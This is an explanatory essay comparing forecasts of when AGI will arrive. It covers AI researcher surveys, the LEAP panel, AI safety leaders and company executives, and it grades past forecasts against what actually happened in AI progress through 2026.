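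Respondents may also have read the occupation question as one about adoption, although they were told not to, or as including more physical work. The order of the questions may also have contributed. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a particular hard job brings to mind obstacles that thinking about "every task" doesn't. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, where AI has since advanced fastest.

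The 2016 survey showed the gap too. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median respondent then put an even chance of full automation 100 years away. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the 2023 edition "full of contradictions". Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results. Seven gave at least one of the two dates, and six of those gave only the earlier one, for HLMI.

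### Turning answers into a curve

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers to see how much the published dates depended on the method. He made three main changes to the calculation:

1. He treated tasks and occupations as two versions of one question and gave them equal weight.
2. He replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three of a respondent's points. The original curves sometimes missed badly. One person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%.
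3. He took the median of the respondents' probabilities for each year instead of the mean.

The result is a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Combining the questions and switching from the mean to the median changed the result a great deal, but the new curves had almost no effect.

Suppose that five researchers put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 0%, 0%, 1%, 5% and 90%. The mean is 19%, though four of the five think it very unlikely, and the median is 1%. For dates in the far future the effect reverses, because a few people who say "never" pull the mean down. With the original method, full automation doesn't reach an 80% chance until 2843. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is the better choice. (Averaging the years directly would be worse. AI Impacts entered "never" as 100 million years, so the mean answer for a 90% chance of full automation is about a million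 years.)

The date of 2073 is a compromise between conflicting answers, and few respondents may believe it. One large group thinks full automation by 2080 or 2100 is nearly certain, and another thinks it is nearly impossible. For the combined question, the middle half of researchers put the chance by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. They don't seem to know how far apart they are, since only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about HLMI. Given this evidence, Adamczewski is right to prefer that people quote two points on the curve rather than a single year.

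AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, with 1,580 respondents. It sums up the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

### A panel that forecasts its own opinion

In LEAP's much more recent wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, experts gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, their median date was 2050. The superforecasters on the panel also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

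These are forecasts of whether and when people will agree that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that more than half of LEAP's panellists will say that it does, and for the year when that will happen. The Institute relies on the panel's judgement because nobody is going to test an AI against a 90th-percentile professional in every office occupation. But if a system met the definition in 2040 and the panel took three years to agree, the correct answer would be 2043. An easily impressed panel could also agree before any system met the definition.

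The definition leaves room for such arguments. In a footnote, the Institute summarises it as the first year when a commercial system beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher standard of skill than the 90th percentile, but it doesn't require success in every occupation and sets no limit on cost. Such disagreements would plausibly shift the date by a few years, much less than the 26 years between the experts' 25% and 75% dates.

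In an earlier LEAP question, from 2025, the Institute described several scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked panellists what share of the panel would eventually say that each one matched reality best. The average answer for the scenario of rapid progress was 23%, which the Institute's first report presented as a 23% chance that rapid progress would happen. The Institute corrected the wording after critics objected, among them a pseudonymous writer called titotal (see the comments under *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute's announcement of the panel). Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still repeated the original wording in a blog post that December.

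The two statements are very different. A forecaster who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario sees no chance of a majority for it. Another might see a 46% chance that just over half will choose it and a 54% chance that nobody will. That forecaster's expected share is also 23%. So an answer of 23% is compatible with any probability of a majority from zero to 46%. The AGI question in wave 8 avoids this problem because forecasters directly estimate the chance that a majority will agree.

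Wave 8 also included a question close to whether AI could become a second intelligent species. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which electricity is level 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10. Experts gave level 10 an 11% chance and superforecasters 8.5%. The experts' answers about AGI imply about a 20% chance that it will exist by 2039, nearly twice their figure for level 10. Either they think AGI could exist for a while without changing the world that much, or they didn't compare their two answers.

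### People who work on AI safety

The earliest dates in any of these surveys come from people who work on risks from AI. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting about threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees when there would be a 50% chance of AGI. The median answer among the 59 people who agreed to share theirs was 2033. Half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, the latest was 2045, and 22% of respondents gave AGI at least an even chance by 2030.

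The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people, even if employers hadn't yet adopted it. Those jobs include a lot of manual work, and some respondents said they chose a later date because of it. One would have chosen a date one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs.

The narrow spread shows that the respondents' best guesses were similar, but not that they were sure of them. Lifland's own forecast in December 2025 had almost six decades between its 10% and 90% dates. The respondents also have similar backgrounds. A survey of AI safety leaders leaves out most people who expect AGI in a hundred years, because they have little reason to build a career around its dangers.

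A critic added that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared ideas and had then given them the same memos to read. One organiser accepted that the guests were a selected group but thought many had answered before reading the memos. The complaint about the memos mainly concerned which risks deserve more money, so it matters less for the forecast dates than the complaint about the guest list.

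### Company leaders and their incentives

The leaders of AI companies have given even earlier dates. Wladawsky-Berger, summarising LEAP's comparison, puts their predictions of human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) wrote that "powerful AI", which he describes as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could arrive as early as 2026 but might also take much longer. People who repeat this as a prediction for 2026 are treating an early possibility, something like a date with a 10% chance of being met, as a median forecast.

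The usual objection is that these people have a financial motive, since a chief executive who says AGI is close can raise money more easily and faces few consequences if it turns out to be late. But executives also have reasons to sound cautious. Amodei wrote that companies that talk up the benefits of AI can come across as propagandists. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI, claimed that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express more fear in private (quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026).

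Company leaders also know things that outsiders don't, including how well their unreleased models perform, so we can't correct their predicted dates just by knowing their incentives. Their track record is a better guide. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that they had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months.

Some researchers now give warnings instead of dates. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Such a loss of control would require very capable AI, so Christiano must give some weight to such AI arriving soon. But "meaningful" could mean 3% or 30%, and a person can take a 3% risk extremely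 seriously while expecting AGI in the 2040s.

### The groups side by side

| Who | When they answered | What has to exist | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines that can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| AI researchers, both questions combined by Adamczewski | October 2023 | Either of the above | 2073 |
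| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI at non-physical work, according to most panellists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AI that could do over 90% of 2025 jobs | 2033 |
| Company leaders | by 2025 | "Human-level AI", without a common definition | 2026–2029 (range of statements) |

Differences in definition don't explain why some groups gave earlier dates than others. The AI safety leaders had to allow for robots and LEAP's panellists didn't, yet the safety leaders' date is 17 years earlier. The AI researchers gave 2047 for a harder milestone than the one for which LEAP's experts gave 2050, and they answered two and a half years earlier. Who answers clearly matters, but the AI researchers' own two dates are 69 years apart, even though they come from random samples of the same population.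 A forecaster therefore can't just pick the most trustworthy group and copy its number.

It also isn't obvious which group that would be. AI researchers know the technology but have no special training in forecasting, and Grace advises treating their answers as rough estimates. Superforecasters have proved their skill mostly on political and economic events that resolved within a year or so. The two groups gave almost the same date on the LEAP panel, which is mildly reassuring.

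Short-term accuracy so far doesn't clearly favor forecasters with either earlier or later timelines. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. Those who expected it later predicted the year's results slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Forecasters who expect the same test scores next year can still differ by decades about what those scores lead to.

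### How fast a survey goes out of date

The researchers who gave 2047 answered a year before OpenAI released its first reasoning model and about two years before agents became useful to most programmers. They expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, but it took three. Processing the answers adds to the delay, and in October 2025 Grace still described the results of the 2024 survey as "coming soon".

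LEAP publishes much faster, but wave 8 was already becoming outdated before it closed. Its experts expected the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR estimated the horizon of a Claude Mythos preview at 3.1 hours. Every survey in the table also came before METR's November report on Anthropic, which led the AI Futures Project to move its forecasts much earlier.

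A new round of these surveys would probably give earlier dates, though perhaps not by much. LEAP asked the same 264 experts and superforecasters about AI's impact twice, nine months apart. On Silver's ten-level scale, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Median forecasts can also stay the same for a long time. Müller and Bostrom polled experts for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), before large language models existed, and the median respondent gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. LEAP's experts and superforecasters, who had seen AI agents do a day's programming, chose the same decade.

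## How accurate have past forecasts been?

Nobody can check the dates in those surveys yet. But people have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of their dates have passed without it. In the past few years, most forecasting errors have been underestimates of how fast AI would improve.

### Machines that were due by 1980

The best-known failed forecast came from Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research. He wrote in 1960, in a passage often dated to its 1965 reprint, that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, points out that people usually quote this without its context. Simon went on to say that humans would keep their greatest economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with people face to face. The forecast is less extreme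 than it sounds, since Simon didn't expect machines to take every job, but it was still badly wrong about what machines could do by 1980.

Simon also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, so the expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24.

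Other researchers were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take longer. More than half gave dates that had passed by 2022, but the 42% could still be right. Muehlhauser also found that after about 1973 few experts talked about human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the early failures. The 1980s boom was mostly in "expert systems", programs for narrow commercial jobs such as configuring computer orders. So it's an exaggeration to say that AI researchers have promised human-level machines in every decade.

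### Always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. Their database held 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern.

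They also tested the theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. The theory did poorly, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting when AI would arrive. This is plausible, because people become good at judgements when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody gets that kind of feedback about AGI. But their evidence about experts rested on a mistake. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the spreadsheet of predictions they used didn't record who was an expert. They had apparently misread a column showing whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. The same forecaster, I. J. Good, appears in both groups.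 Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

The habit of predicting a date 10 to 25 years away is real, but it was strongest among enthusiasts when Armstrong sorted the predictions by what people worked on. Such dates made up 54% of predictions by researchers trying to build AGI, 47% of those by futurists, 27% by other AI researchers and 13% by everyone else.

The sample also favours people with exciting predictions. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version with 65 predictions, finds that people who publicly volunteer a date tend to give one roughly a decade earlier than similar people do in surveys. Muehlhauser traced about 70% of those predictions to three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, and people interviewed by one blogger.

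A more basic problem with using these failures to argue that AGI is far away is that, until AGI exists, the only forecasts anyone can grade are those that were too early. We already know that a forecast of 1980 was wrong. A forecast of 2150 could be more than a century too late, but we won't know until AGI arrives. The old record is a good reason to distrust confident dates and give wide ranges, but not to add twenty years to everyone's median.

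### Too slow since 2022

Forecasts of AI's progress over a year or two are much easier to grade. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, including superforecasters and subject specialists, to forecast threats to humanity and related trends. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all, and that language models scored much higher than forecast on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. But across all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as the specialists, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

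In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found a similar order. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd, who had been more optimistic than most. Company leaders mostly overestimated it. Todd's rule of thumb is that when they said something would happen in six months, it happened in six to 18 months.

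| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion in July 2026 |

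FrontierMath was the clearest miss. Todd had expected models to reach 97% in 2030, but they came close more than three years early. He blames two mistakes. At the time, he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points, even though going from 2% to 4% on a hard test is about as big an improvement as going from 10% to 20%. A model with a very low score may therefore be only a few such steps from a high one.

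Todd did better on time horizons. He forecast an 80% horizon of six hours by December, which requires only one doubling in the eight months after April. That is slower than even the average pace of one doubling every seven months since 2019.

The revenue forecast was still too low after the later correction to OpenAI's figures. Todd puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at around $65 billion in September, and adding about $50 billion for OpenAI brings the total to well over $90 billion. Todd may have made the opposite mistake, since his median forecast for all the leading companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which now looks too high.

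Grading in October can show that a forecast for December was too low, but not that it was too high, because the figure could still be reached by the end of the year. This makes forecasters look somewhat more pessimistic than they were. It can't explain the misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, where models had passed Todd's figures for the end of 2026 a year early.

The biggest miss was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. AI solved one in 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict such progress, and in 2025 the AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

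This error is more relevant to AGI than the others because it wasn't only about test scores. Todd had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new insights, but in mathematics, at least, the gap was much narrower.

Some forecasts have been fairly accurate. After ChatGPT came out, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the dates AI researchers gave for 32 milestones in a 2016 survey with what had happened, and judged them "just right" overall. But AI researchers have also been 28 years out on mathematics, so a good record in one period doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts in the next.

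### A survey that got 2025 nearly right

Some forecasters foresaw the pace of AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI analysed a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Most had found the survey through social media or a newsletter, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
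|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
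| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, though the near-perfect one for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3 scored far above the previous record. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it.

The forecasts were least accurate on revenue, partly because the survey gave an out-of-date starting figure. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold, so even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of only $19 billion. Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. They judged their uncertainty fairly well on the benchmarks, where between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained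 the answer, but less well on revenue, where only 58% did.

In this survey, people with short and long timelines did about equally well. On the benchmark questions, those who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 scored −0.014 on average, and those who expected it later scored +0.059. Scores on the leaderboard ranged from about −6 to 2.

This doesn't mean that short and long timelines are equally likely to be right. Nine in ten respondents expected HLMI by 2040, so the "long" group mostly expected it in the 2030s. Hardly anyone in the survey expected it to take until 2080. The scores also can't settle disagreements like the one between Lifland and Erdil. According to Epoch AI, their AGI dates were more than a decade apart largely because Erdil thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close AGI is.

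### Is *AI 2027* on schedule?

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. It includes many figures so that people can check it. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates how fast each measure moved compared with the scenario. OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario was published. The scenario had leading companies reaching $500 billion two months later, but OpenAI took six months, about a third of the predicted pace. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were also well behind, but OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion instead of the predicted $18 billion.

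Overall, they estimate that events have moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the events the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

This average depends on which predictions it includes. A critic quoted on the blog Second Thoughts complained that the 65% came mainly from benchmark scores and data centres. On the measure closest to the scenario's central claim, how much AI speeds up AI research, the critic put progress at only 17% of what the authors had predicted. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised their overall figure to 70–90%, but they had dropped some predictions whose dates had passed, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the rise doesn't simply mean that AI sped up. They also listed some clear misses. China had apparently not merged its AI projects as the scenario described, and the survey they used to track public concern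 about AI showed no increase.

An earlier grading put AI's speed-up of research far behind the scenario's schedule, but in November Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that it was five months ahead. If both gradings are right, AI's contribution to research grew extraordinarily fast in 2026. It is at least as likely that one of them is far off, since each relies on a rough estimate of something nobody can measure directly.

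The authors' own forecasts have moved a lot too. They never said that AGI would probably arrive in 2027. It was roughly the single most likely year, and their medians were later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complains that newspapers compared that most likely year with the medians in a later update, which made the delay look bigger than it was. The table gives medians throughout, with AGI meaning Top-Expert-Dominating AI:

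| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI | Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | Lifland, Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | – | – | November 2027 | January 2030 |

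In November 2026 the group gave no new medians in this form, but it estimated a 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, which means the median forecast of its more optimistic members is again in 2027.

AI Futures Project moved its dates later in 2025 partly because it corrected its model and then built a new one, and partly because AI was helping programmers less than it had assumed. In 2026 it moved the dates earlier because time horizons kept growing quickly and coding agents became popular. In April it also reported that Kokotajlo was impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to lower his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one.

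Forecasts should change with the evidence, but people who weigh evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next change. Before 2025, Lifland's AGI median moved steadily earlier, from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035 and then 2032, which suggests that each change was too small. The median became four years later during 2025, then began moving earlier again in 2026. A reader looking for a single date from this group would have got a very different one depending on the month. The ranges have been more dependable. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave his 10% and 90% dates for Automated Coder as June 2027 and October 2070, a range that covers nearly all his estimates since 2021.

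### From next year's scores to AGI

A forecaster who was right about 2025 has correctly predicted benchmarks a year ahead. Predicting when AGI will arrive also requires knowing which abilities AGI needs, whether the benchmarks measure them, and whether the trend will last. Nobody has had feedback on any of these. The early results for Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027, are inconclusive. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, one (that open models would fade) as clearly wrong, and four as still open or too early to grade.

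The recent misses are also closer to one large surprise than to a dozen independent ones, so they count for less than their number suggests. Reasoning models raised scores in mathematics, programming and science at about the same time, so a forecaster who didn't foresee them would have guessed too low on all three. This shows that forecasters can miss a new method that speeds up progress, and they could miss an obstacle just as easily.

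Errors about AI's wider effects have been more mixed. Forecasters underestimated AI revenue and overestimated public concern. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Epoch AI quotes Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but useful at the slower rate predicted by people with long timelines.

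Forecasts have erred partly because AI performance depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that its author had expected time horizons to be about four times longer on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. The real ratio seems to be about 20. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, horizons are two or three times shorter than on METR's. The same models could therefore have horizons 40 to 60 times longer on one kind of programming than on another. Most benchmarks consist of work that is easy to check, so forecasts based on ordinary office work tend to be too low for benchmarks, and forecasts based on benchmarks tend to predict change in offices too soon. Slow adoption makes those office predictions even less accurate.

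AI revenue looks like an exception because it measures usefulness and beat the forecasts, but it is still tiny compared with the world's wages. Sales, mostly to programmers and other early users, can grow fivefold in a year and hardly show up in national statistics. A forecaster could therefore misjudge revenue by a factor of two and still forecast GDP accurately.

Anthropic has said it expects "powerful AI", its term for something close to AGI, by early 2027, a prominent forecast that is nearly due. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicted that this would be clearly proved wrong by mid-2027. It also predicted that AI might be making research engineering at the leading companies about twice as fast by early 2027. If METR's estimates for Anthropic are right, the speedup there had probably passed that level by October 2026. Redwood's forecast may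 therefore turn out to be too cautious about the models, even if it is right that powerful AI won't arrive by early 2027.
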